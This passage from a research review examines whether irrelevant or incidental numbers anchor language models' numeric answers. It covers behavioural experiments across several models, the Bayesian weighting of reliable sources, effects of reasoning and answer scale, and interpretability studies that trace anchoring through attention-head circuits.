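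Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found a more extreme contrast on the textbook anchoring task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was not anchored at all on real facts, but it followed the anchor almost completely on invented quantities. Bose notes that this may be rational, because the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity. That reasoning doesn't apply to a number from a slot machine, but the model's knowledge matters for SynAnchors too. The SynAnchors questions are deliberately obscure, so the results probably overstate how often a stray number would change an answer about a familiar fact.

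### High anchors and low anchors

High anchors changed the distributions more than low anchors did in all six models, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. The difference was largest when certainty was moderate.

The base models' answers moved toward the anchor more consistently than those of the instruction-tuned models. The two base models moved toward it on at least 92% of questions, whether it was high or low. The instruction-tuned Llama model did so on 78% of questions after high anchors and 64% after low ones. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the figures were 86% and 50%, and 50% is what we would expect if the direction were random. The distilled models were in between, at 74% to 92%.

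Owusu and Feldman interpret the asymmetry as a sign that models are more sensitive to numbers that push their answers upward. However, their control prompt contains only the question. If mentioning slot machines slightly raised the answers regardless of the number, high anchors would appear to have a larger effect and low anchors a smaller one. The instruction-tuned models they tested show this pattern.

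Another difficulty is that both anchors are among the nine candidates. Language models often repeat strings that have appeared in a prompt, so "64" may become a more likely answer simply because the prompt contains "64". Suppose a model gives 64 a probability of 5% and its other candidates average 75, so the expected age is 74.5. If the slot machine raises the probability of 64 to 15% and the others shrink in proportion, the expected age falls to 73.4. The model appears to have moved a year toward the anchor, even though every other candidate, including nearby ones such as 67 and 70, has become less likely.

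Repetition of this kind would still be an effect of an irrelevant number, and it would matter in practice if the number were a plausible answer. But it differs from anchoring as psychologists usually describe it, where a low number lowers people's estimates in general. It would also have little effect on an open question if the model hardly ever gave the anchor as its answer.

### Results with matched controls

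In June 2026, Owusu and colleagues addressed the problem of the missing sentence with matched controls, which kept the sentence but replaced its number with X's. They asked 100 questions, including the 27-day one, each with nine lettered options. The table gives the shifts in expected value as fractions of the answer range.

| Model | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor | Questions moving toward low anchor | Questions moving toward high anchor |
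|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 98% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 75% | 82% |

All eight shifts are toward the anchor. The words about the slot machine can't explain them, since the control prompts contain the same words. The mere presence of a number can't explain them either, because it would move the answers in the same direction after both anchors. The value of the number must therefore matter. These results are the best available evidence that an incidental number can change a language model's answer.

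The size of the effect varies a lot between models. On the 27-day question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average shifts would lower the answer by about five days after an anchor of 15 and raise it by about seven after 49. Since the anchors are the ends of the answer list, the gap between the two shifts, as a fraction of the list's range, is roughly an anchoring index. It is 0.34 for this model, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B and less than 0.1 for both Llama models. People given comparison anchors typically score 0.4 to 0.6, although they aren't limited to a list of answers.

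The advantage of high anchors is less consistent here. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved further and more often toward the low anchors, but in the earlier test it had moved toward the high ones more often. This fits the suspicion that the slot-machine sentence had been raising its answers, though the two tests also differ in their questions and answer format. The other three models still moved further after high anchors, which may be partly due to the anchors' positions. On the 27-day question, the high anchor is 22 days from the truth and the low one only 12, so a model that tends toward the right answer has more room to move up.

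The averages also hide many questions on which a model did not behave as expected. Owusu and colleagues counted how often the low anchor lowered the answer and the high anchor raised it on the same question. Both happened on 85% (Llama) and 93% (Qwen) of questions for the base models, but on only 58% and 66% for the instruction-tuned ones. The distributions of the instruction-tuned models nevertheless changed more. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the total variation distance was 0.37 after low anchors and 0.44 after high ones, about twice that of its base model. Much of that change must therefore have been something other than movement toward the anchor.

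A model that answers by choosing a lettered option can't simply repeat the anchor. But the anchor is still among the options, and the model may favour the letter next to a number it has just seen. Owusu and colleagues measured how the odds of the correct option against the anchor's option changed. In the Llama base model, these odds typically fell by a factor of 1.1 after low anchors and 1.4 after high ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they fell by factors of about 40 and 1,200. Even a 1,200-fold fall need not change the answer if the correct option was initially millions of times more likely than the anchor's option.

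These figures show that the anchor's own option gained on the correct one, but not whether values near the anchor also gained. Leaving the anchor off the list of options could test this. If the slot machine stops on 15 and 15 is not an option, the model should still favour the lowest remaining options if the anchor pulls it toward low numbers in general, but not if it only tends to match the number it saw.

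Open answers would avoid the problem of the list. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a large simulation of this kind, covering 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. In a third of them, the anchor was incidental. The anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1, but that range pools incidental numbers with comparison anchors and with numbers embedded in the prompt in other ways. Vaccaro uses the simulation to illustrate how much results depend on a researcher's choices and draws no conclusion from it about whether models are anchored.

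Lou and Sun's experiment does not appear to test the effect of irrelevant numbers, although eight of its 62 questions include a hint that the dataset classes as irrelevant. One of these questions asks how many upvotes a Reddit post will get and mentions that the forum has 25,200 subscribers. The number of subscribers is some guide to the number of votes, and it appears in every version of the prompt. The low and high anchors that Lou and Sun compare are the fewest and most votes that recent posts received, which are good evidence about the answer.

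### How these tests differ from the human ones

The number in the slot-machine sentence is much more prominent than the 97 in Studio 97, because the sentence comes directly before the question and contains little besides the number. Models also learn from ordinary text, where neighbouring sentences are usually related, so a number just before a question would normally be relevant.

The closest experiment on people is probably the one in which Wilson and colleagues had students copy an ID number from a sticky note. The number had small, inconsistent effects when students did not have to compare it with anything. The failed replications on people tested numbers that are easier to overlook, so they don't conflict with the shifts in language models.

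Effect sizes are also hard to compare between people and models. In human studies, d depends on how much people vary. Repeated answers from one model vary only through random sampling, which the experimenter can adjust with a setting called temperature. The resulting d can be misleading, as in a study that Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) repeated in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. The study asks whether a company executive caused a side effect intentionally, and compares harmful side effects with helpful ones. People in Many Labs 2 showed an effect of d = 1.75. GPT-4o's effect was 10.4 at a temperature of 1 and 21.6 at 0.5, because its answers hardly varied.

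No published study appears to have given a model the original shirt, phone or restaurant questions, which would be the most direct comparison.

Researchers have twice repeated parts of Many Labs 2 with language models, but they left out the phone study both times. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 of the 28 studies on GPT-3.5. They dropped the others because those used pictures, compared countries or had other features that a text-only model could not handle. They could not analyse six of the 14 because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. Saynova and colleagues later ran the same 14 studies on GPT-4o and three smaller models.

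A newer collection also leaves out incidental numbers. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the tasks from 12 human studies, including Jacowitz and Kahneman's comparison anchors. They scored only effects that later research on people supports, which would exclude the phone study anyway.

Many current models accept images, so pictures are no longer much of an obstacle, and a restaurant's name can be given in text alone. A simple experiment would describe the same restaurant under several names that differ only in their number, and ask what a meal there costs. The names should be new, because a model's training data may include discussions of Studio 17 and Studio 97. There should also be many names, because thousands of answers about one restaurant would measure precisely how a model treats that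 restaurant but provide little evidence about numbers in names generally.

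## How the number's source, the model and the test design change the result

The clearest evidence that a slot machine's number can change an answer comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Jhang tested larger and newer models and varied what the prompt said about the number. One prompt described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and another described the same number as a figure from a reliable reference source. A model's answers should shift equally far in both cases if numbers affect them regardless of source, but only in the second case if the model uses numbers as evidence.

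### The same number from two sources

Jhang used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5, so a true answer of 390 gave anchors of 585 and 260. Each model answered every question without an anchor, after each anchor from the random-number generator, and after each anchor from the reliable source. The closest precedent Jhang mentions is AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues that also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

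The measure is the log index, which is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the model copies them. Jhang decided in advance that an index below 0.1 would be too small to matter. With these anchors, 0.1 means answers are about 8% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. For the column on known answers, Jhang checked how often the models were right without an anchor in a trial with ten other questions.

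| Model | Already known | Index, random number | Index, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.030 (−0.156 to 0.087) | 0.429 (0.301 to 0.555) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.019 (−0.069 to 0.098) | 0.490 (0.379 to 0.602) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.042 (−0.047 to 0.183) | 0.221 (0.128 to 0.323) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.034 (0.006 to 0.072) | 0.009 (−0.212 to 0.164) |
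| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.039 (−0.944 to 0.978) | −0.017 (−0.850 to 0.492) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.946 (−0.231 to 2.231) | −0.371 (−1.402 to 0.442) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers 42% and 49% higher after the reliable source's high figure than after its low one, but the random number had almost no effect. The intervals for the random number rule out an effect close to the 0.4 to 0.6 typical of people.

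A random number may also have no effect because the model already learned the correct answer in training. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because these models could already answer too many of the trial questions. But prior knowledge alone can't explain why the random number didn't change the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the reliable source did change them. Neither source changed Gemini's answers at its high reasoning setting, so prior knowledge alone could explain that result.

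Qwen3-8B's index of 0.946 is more likely to reflect noise than almost complete copying. The interval includes zero, and the model also appears to have moved away from the reliable source, which would be very odd for a model that copies random numbers. Each index rests on one answer per anchor, and the anchors are so close together that the index magnifies any difference between the answers. If a model that doesn't know the answer happens to guess 300 after the low anchor and 450 after the high one, that question gets an index of 0.5. If one answer is a thousand times larger than the other, perhaps because the model mixed up the units, the index is about 8.5 or −8.5, which is enough to change the average over 50 questions by 0.17.

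The index of 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b is about as small as Gemini's, but its interval runs from strong movement away from the anchor to nearly full copying. Bose found a median index of exactly zero for the same model on general-knowledge questions. Unlike Jhang's average, a median is barely affected by a few extreme answers.

Jhang also had the models give five estimates with weights, then took the weighted average. This made the two weaker models' answers steadier. Qwen3-8B's index for the reliable source rose clearly, by 0.968 (0.185 to 1.929), to 0.598 (0.378 to 0.807), while its index for the random number fell to 0.338 (−0.184 to 1.061). For gpt-oss-120b, the index for the random number rose to 0.197 (0.033 to 0.418), only slightly below the reliable source's 0.281. That 0.197 is the largest effect of a random number in the study whose interval excludes zero, although Jhang did not adjust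 these intervals for the number of comparisons. Neither model's index for the random number changed significantly between formats, so these results don't show whether asking for several estimates reduces anchoring to random numbers.

Another of Jhang's experiments suggests that the weaker models can tell a random cue from an informed one. The models judged how likely it was that one of two everyday options was better for someone. Some prompts said that chance had made one option the current one. In others, an adviser who knew the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. Switching which option was current changed Qwen3-8B's answer by less than two percentage points on average, but switching the adviser's recommendation changed it by 65. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were about one and 50. Answers had to lie between 0% and 100%, so one extreme answer could not distort the average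 as much as in the anchoring experiment. However, the cues were not numbers, so the result doesn't settle how these models respond to a random number.

### From random numbers to incidental ones

Jhang's random numbers came with a question about whether the answer was higher or lower, so they are comparison anchors, which reliably affect people. If GPT-6.1 Sol can compare the answer with a random number and then disregard that number, it can probably also disregard one that merely appears in the prompt. So the result is indirect evidence that incidental numbers have little effect on the strongest models.

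One reason for caution is that Jhang's prompt says the number is random, which may work as a warning. A product name containing 97 and the SynAnchors line about 939 socks in a drawer come with no such warning. A model could be good at ignoring numbers labeled random and still be influenced by unexplained ones.

Second, the two prompts may differ in more than the number's source. Jhang describes the higher-or-lower question only for the random numbers. If the prompts with the reliable source lacked it, the gap between the two indices reflects both the source and the question. This barely changes the conclusion for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the question should have increased the random number's effect, and these models showed almost none.

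We also can't use accuracy to judge whether a model was right to ignore these numbers, because Jhang computed the random anchors from the true answers. A model that copied every random anchor would never be more than 50% too high or a third too low, which is an excellent guess for a question it knows nothing about. The models had no way to know that the anchors were informative.

### When following a number is reasonable

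A model that follows a reliable source isn't necessarily biased. Standard statistics gives a rule for how far it should move. Suppose the model has its own estimate and receives a second one from a source whose errors are independent of its own. The best combination gives each estimate a weight that shrinks as its typical error grows. On a logarithmic scale, with bell-shaped errors, the weight on the source's number is

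w = U² / (U² + E²)

where U is the typical error of the model's own estimate and E is the typical error of the source. The model's own estimate is the same after a high anchor as after a low one, so it cancels out of the log index, and the index of an ideal reasoner is simply w.

Suppose the model's own estimate of a quantity is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the source is usually right to within a factor of 1.5. Then U is ln 2, or 0.69, and E is ln 1.5, or 0.41, so the weight is about 0.75. If the model's estimate is uncertain by only 10%, the weight falls to 0.05. For a random number, E is practically infinite, so the weight is zero however uncertain the model's estimate is.

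An index of 0 is therefore the right standard for the random numbers in Jhang's experiment, but no single value is right for the reliable source. GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's index of 0.49 could be too high or too low, depending on what information each model had about each question. The reliable source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so Gemini's answers were more accurate in this test because they didn't follow it. Not following the source would make the answers less accurate if the source were right and the model's own estimate wrong.

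The rule also fits Bose's results for gpt-oss-120b, whose answers followed anchors on invented quantities but not on known facts. For an invented quantity, U is very large, so even weak evidence should get nearly all the weight. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring experiment did not reduce the anchoring. Its index on invented quantities was 0.90 to 0.96 without this information and 0.98 to 1.01 with it.

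People are usually in between, with an index of about 0.5 even when they know something about the question. Bose points out that the model's results lack this middle range, and that telling bias from sensible use of evidence would require questions about which the model has partial knowledge. An ideal reasoner's index would rise smoothly as its knowledge declined. If a model's index stayed well above this curve, or rose for numbers the model had every reason to think were random, that would be evidence of bias.

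Earlier work did not make this distinction carefully. In Lou and Sun's 2024 forecasting experiment, only 11 of 162 differences between the answers went against the direction of the hints. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint solved the problem, so Lou and Sun recommended supplying hints from several angles. This is good advice for relevant evidence, since someone who knows both the lowest and the highest recent result can make a better forecast than someone who knows only one. Most of the hints were relevant, so the experiment mainly shows that the models used the information they had, and it can't show whether they gave it too much weight.

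Bargaining raises a similar difficulty. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had language models negotiate prices with each other and instructed the sellers to exploit the anchoring effect. They concluded that the models were influenced in the same way as people. But a buyer can infer something about what a seller will accept from the opening price, so ignoring it completely would be a mistake.

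### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons in writing before it answers might recognize that a number is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues found that reasoning models anchored less in negotiations. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no reduction in anchoring when models reasoned for longer.

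Kraishan tested seven models from four families on six biases, with five questions for each bias. The questions come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of decisions that a manager might face. In its anchoring questions, the model estimates a percentage by choosing one of 11 options. The anchored version first tells the model to compare the quantity with a given number, so these are comparison anchors again. Kraishan sampled ten answers per condition and computed

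score = k × (average option with anchor − average option without) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means movement in the direction expected of people.

The average anchoring score was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.111 to 0.215. On a scale with 11 options, this is a shift of about 16 percentage points. All seven models had positive scores, and anchoring was the only one of the six biases that appeared in the human direction. The score doesn't account for how far away the anchor was, so we can't compare it with the anchoring index. The unanchored prompt also lacks the comparison step, so some of the shift may come from that step rather than the number.

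Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning by limiting how many tokens a model could use for reasoning. The average number of reasoning tokens shows that the models often did not follow these limits.

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
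| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The service that passed on the requests converted all three of GPT-5.1's reasoning limits into the same setting, so the eightfold higher limit in the last row doesn't mean that the model reasoned eight times as long as in the second. Reasoning could not be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so Kraishan left out their results at a limit of 0 and compared the two models with related models that don't reason.

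Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens that the models actually used. Across all six biases, no model's shifts became reliably smaller as it reasoned more. Reasoning models had slightly larger shifts than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.157). The separate test for anchoring found no significant trend either.

This last test is the relevant one, but it is weak. It rests on only five questions, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The lowest anchoring score belongs to a reasoning model (0.11 for Qwen3's thinking version) and the highest to a non-reasoning one (0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5), as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. Two extremes out of seven models prove little, but they don't suggest that reasoning is useless. The experiment also provides no evidence about reasoning much longer than 3,000 tokens.

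The studies also differ in how they tested reasoning, which could explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues compared separate models, which differ in size, training and knowledge as well as in whether they reason. Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off within Claude Haiku 4.5 and within GPT-5.1, which isolates the effect of reasoning much better.

The questions also differ. Huang and colleagues mostly asked about facts, such as the number of fjords in Norway. Reasoning can help a model recall such a fact or work it out from others, and a model that is more certain of its answer is harder to sway. The managers' decisions in Kraishan's experiment have no answer to recall. Reasoning might therefore reduce anchoring when it helps a model find a better answer, but not help the model disregard a number when no better answer can be found that way.

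Jhang's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash are compatible with this explanation. More reasoning barely changed the effect of random numbers, which was already tiny at the low setting. But the index for the reliable source fell from 0.221 to 0.009, as we would expect if reasoning had made the model more certain of its own answers. When the model gave five estimates, the fall was smaller, from 0.241 to 0.158, so the evidence is only suggestive.

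### Restating every number

Kraishan tried to reduce anchoring by telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score on all five questions and in five of the seven models. Kraishan reports that reasoning did not lower it as consistently.

The average reduction was only 0.015, however, about a tenth of the original effect. On a percentage scale, the instruction would reduce a shift of 16 points to between 14 and 15. The reduction was also not statistically significant (p = 0.057). A simpler test that only counts how many questions moved in the right direction gives p = 0.063, the lowest value that five questions can produce. The experiment was too small to establish this effect, and the contrast with reasoning compares two uncertain results.

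It is also unclear why the instruction would help. Restating a number could make a model notice that the number is arbitrary, but it also repeats the number just before the answer. A larger experiment should compare this instruction with one to restate something other than the numbers, because any extra task might change the answers a little.

### How the answer scale affects the result

The scale on which a model answers may also affect the result. In a small pilot, Jhang gave GPT-4o-mini problems about the combined success rate of two groups, together with an irrelevant high or low number. When the model answered on a scale from 0 to 100, its answers were 3.27 percentage points higher after the high number than after the low one. When it answered on a scale from 0 to 13, the gap was 0.87 points after conversion to percentages. Each condition had only four problems, so the difference may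 well be due to chance.

A later experiment shows why such a reduction would be hard to interpret even if it were real. Jhang gave four models probability problems that contained several relevant percentages. When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, 31% of responses repeated one of these percentages, compared with fewer than 1% on a scale from 0 to 13. But the average error was almost seven percentage points higher on the 0 to 13 scale.

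Another version of the problems used counts instead of percentages, and the smallest number was 22. The answer scale ended at 13, so a test that looks for copied numbers would find none, even if the numbers had influenced the model's answers. The same applies to incidental numbers. A model that rates an essay from 1 to 5 can't repeat the 97 in the essay's title, but the 97 might still lead it to give a higher score.

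### One research question and 2,430 tests

Vaccaro varied many such choices at once to show how much they can affect a conclusion. The simulation combines

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (one that gives the model a human-like persona, one that offers an incentive, and none)
- three distances between the anchor and the expected answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the prompt, or incidentally)
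- five questions
- two rules for outliers, which either keep or remove them.

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 combinations, each with its own anchoring index. The indices run from below 0 to above 1. A researcher who reported only some of the combinations could conclude that models are anchored like people, that they are not anchored at all, or that they move away from anchors. Vaccaro warns that even a result that holds for three models from different families can mislead if the researcher selected it from a much larger set. This is the main argument of the paper, which recommends that researchers fix such choices in advance.

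The warning is justified, but we can't tell from the range alone how much the true effect varies. With so many results, the extremes will be far apart even if the true index is always the same. The outlier rule changes only the analysis, so the 2,430 indices presumably come from 1,215 sets of answers. Suppose the true index were 0.4 in all of them, whatever the model, prompt or question, and chance errors had a standard deviation of 0.25. The lowest of the 1,215 results would then be about −0.4 and the highest about 1.2, so this range would also run from below 0 to above 1.

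Some of the variation should be real, because the combinations include conditions that we expect to differ. A comparison anchor has a much stronger effect on people than an incidental number. If the same were true of models, with an index of 0.5 for comparisons and 0 for incidental numbers, the results would vary widely without contradicting each other, because they would measure different effects.

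To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run each combination of model, prompt, question and way of presenting the anchor several times. The differences between repeated runs would show how much of the spread is noise, and the rest could be divided among those four factors. If most of the remaining spread came from the questions, for instance, a study with five questions would be unreliable however many models it tested.

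Vaccaro gives no separate result for the 810 combinations with incidental anchors. The 810 with comparison anchors use the same models, questions and system prompts, so comparing the two sets would show directly whether a number that is merely present affects models less than one they have to consider as a possible answer, as it does in people.

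## How a number in the prompt reaches the answer inside a model

When a prompt begins with "The slot machine stopped on 49" and continues with a question, the number comes many tokens before the model's answer. For the number to affect the answer, some part of the network has to carry information from one to the other. Researchers have looked for that part by changing values inside the network and measuring how the answer changes.

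### Attention and copying

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. At each position, an attention head gives that position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the vector. If a head at the final position gives the token "49" a weight of 0.6, most of what it adds comes from that token. The feed-forward block transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

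Attention heads called induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, induction heads make "B" more likely to come next. This helps a model spell an unusual name consistently or follow a format from examples. Copying numbers is useful too. When small models write out a calculation, their final answer mostly comes from copying a number in that text, according to *The Readout Shortcut* (2026).

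Models also copy when there is no reason to. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes, which made the model more likely to give that word as the answer. Such words usually had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 beforehand, and mentioning them could multiply it by 10 to 100. They call this effect contextual entrainment.

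They also found that disabling 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads removed most of the effect for questions about capital cities. A wrong capital mentioned in the prompt ranked about 38th on average among possible next tokens. With the 36 heads disabled, it fell to about 1,290th, much closer to its rank of 1,757th when the prompt didn't mention it.

Other kinds of question gave different sets of heads, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap in the same model. They selected 80 heads for each of 19 relations, and another 80 for all the relations together. On average, each relation's set shared 33 heads with the general set, when about six would be expected by chance.

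These experiments used words, but something similar happens with numbers. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models that accept images were asked to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. They repeated the wrong number in 43% to 64% of cases. Disabling three to ten attention heads reduced this to between 1% and 10% and hardly affected ordinary counting. However, the number was part of the instruction, so there was some reason to use it.

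### From the slot machine to a lettered option

Owusu and colleagues looked for how an irrelevant number reaches a model's answer. Suppose that in their 27-day question, which follows a slot-machine sentence containing 49, option C is 27 and option H is 49. At option H, an attention head might attend to the matching number in the slot-machine sentence and mark the option's number as one that has appeared before. A head in a later layer could then bring that mark and the letter to the final position, raising the logit of "H". This route is a guess, because the experiment shows which connections matter but not what information they carry.

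The outcome to explain is a single score for how far the correct option is ahead of the anchor's option:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

If C has a logit of 8 and H has a logit of 5, m is 3 and the model is about 20 times as likely to answer C as H. If the slot machine lowers m to 1, C is only 2.7 times as likely as H. For each question, Owusu and colleagues compared m after the anchored prompt with m after the matched control, which has X's in place of the number. They repeated this with four orders of the options, giving 400 pairs of prompts for each anchor direction.

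However, m is an imperfect proxy for anchoring. The drop in m after high anchors had a rank correlation with the shift in the average answer of 0.75 for the Llama base model, but only 0.18 for the instruction-tuned Llama. A pathway that fully explained m might therefore explain little of the shift in the instruction-tuned model's average answer.

### Estimating which connections matter

Activation patching tests a component directly. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, inserts the component's output from one run into the other, and measures how m changes. Each component needs its own run, and testing the connections between components this way would take far longer, because Llama-3.1-8B has about half a million pairs of an earlier and a later attention head.

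Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (output after anchor − output in control) × (slope of m with respect to that output)

If a component's output differs by 0.2 between the prompts, and m rises by 3 for each unit of that output, the estimated effect is 0.6. A single backward calculation through the network gives this slope for every component. The estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line as the output changes, which is often wrong. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slopes at several points between the two prompts.

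Owusu and colleagues ranked both the components and the connections between them, with and without this refinement. They then tested each ranking by keeping only its top part, called a circuit, at the values from the control prompt. Everything else received its values from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries the number's effect, keeping it at its control values should bring m back to the control level:

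faithfulness = (m with circuit kept − m after anchor) / (m in control − m after anchor)

Suppose m is 5 in the control and 3 after the anchor. If keeping the circuit gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.8.

They calculated this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the network, then took the area under the curve. Ranking connections with integrated gradients worked best, with areas of 0.915 to 0.971 across the four models and both anchor directions. Ranking whole components gave areas of only 0.36 to 0.71. A head sends its output to many later components, and apparently only some of these connections carry the number's effect.

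An area of 0.971 mostly reflects large circuits, because those with more than a fifth of all connections take up four fifths of the curve's width. It doesn't mean that a small circuit restores 97% of the gap. Even randomly chosen connections score about 0.25, because the curve must reach 1 once the circuit includes everything. Results for circuits with only 5% of connections are more informative. The table shows their faithfulness when the ranking came from the same model and anchor direction, from the opposite anchor direction, or from the other version of the model (base or instruction-tuned). Values above 1 mean that the circuit raised m beyond its control level.

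| Model and anchor | Own ranking | Opposite anchor's ranking | Other version's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
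| Llama-3.1-8B, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Random circuits of this size restored practically nothing, so the rankings pick out connections that matter. But they are far from perfect. For the instruction-tuned Llama after low anchors, the ranking from high anchors worked twice as well as the model's own.

### What low and high anchors share

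The pathways for low and high anchors lie at nearly the same depth. Within each model, the two profiles of attribution across layers correlate above 0.99, and their average depths differ by less than 1% of the network, or about a third of a layer. Roughly two thirds of the connections in the 5% circuit for low anchors are also in the 5% circuit for high anchors, compared with 5% expected by chance.

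Owusu and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared pathway, which is plausible because the two prompts differ only in the number. But m can't show whether this pathway matches the slot machine's number to the same number among the options or carries information about its approximate size.

Base and instruction-tuned models share almost as many connections (64% to 66%), but their circuits transfer less reliably. For low anchors, the faithfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's circuit falls from 0.917 to 0.291 when its connections are chosen using the ranking from the instruction-tuned version. Larger circuits transfer well, so instruction tuning seems to preserve the broad pathway while changing which connections matter most. A fix developed on a base model could therefore fail after further training.

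The circuits also do more than move the number. Links between attention heads and feed-forward blocks make up 4% to 5% of all connections, but 18% to 31% of those in the 5% circuits. The feed-forward blocks presumably transform the information, though nobody has identified how.

### Early layers or late ones

Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens in the early layers. They first ran a prompt normally, then added random noise to the vectors of selected tokens, including the anchor. Finally, they restored the original value of one token in one layer and measured how far this brought back the original answer probabilities:

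recovery = D(original, noisy) − D(original, restored)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Only four of the ten questions had irrelevant numbers, and the other six had comparison anchors. All ten came from questions on which the model had already been classified as anchored. On the four with irrelevant numbers, restoring the number had some effect in early layers but rarely in later ones. Restoring the subject of the question had a larger effect.

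The fading in later layers is only weak evidence that anchoring is shallow. Once attention heads have copied information about the number to later positions, restoring the activations at the number's position makes little difference, even if later layers still use the copies. Owusu and colleagues count connections at every position, so they can detect these later steps. The noise test also doesn't measure the direction of the effect.

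Both studies nevertheless find mostly early effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one model they share. The apparent conflict comes from the Qwen models, where Owusu and colleagues found most of the attribution in the middle and later layers. Model families may differ in this way, but the task probably matters too. In the waterlily experiment, five of the ten most influential heads in Qwen2-VL were in the first layer. That model had to repeat a number from its instructions, whereas Owusu and colleagues' models had to turn a number into a letter.

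Huang and colleagues also tried DoLa, a method that contrasts an early layer's predictions with the final layer's to reduce the influence of shallow processing. If early layers cause anchoring, DoLa should reduce it. With irrelevant numbers, the share of anchored questions instead rose from 29% to 39% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and stayed at 35% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The measure is noisy, but these results don't support the idea that early layers are the cause.

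### Measuring the number's contribution from outside

Attribution is also possible without looking inside the network. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Felipe Valencia-Clavijo divides each prompt into four parts: a scene such as a spinning wheel, a higher-or-lower question, the final question, and the number. The number's contribution to an answer y is its Banzhaf value, a measure from the theory of voting:

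contribution to y = average of [log P(y) with the number − log P(y) without it]

The average covers all eight ways of including or leaving out the other three parts. Valencia-Clavijo calculates it for each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, averages the 101 results, and compares high anchors with low ones. These are comparison anchors because the number also appears in the higher-or-lower question.

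The six models, all with about seven billion parameters or fewer, mostly gave higher estimates after high anchors, but the number's contribution did not always rise, and in GPT-Neo-125M it often fell. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that models can show anchoring without the number contributing more.

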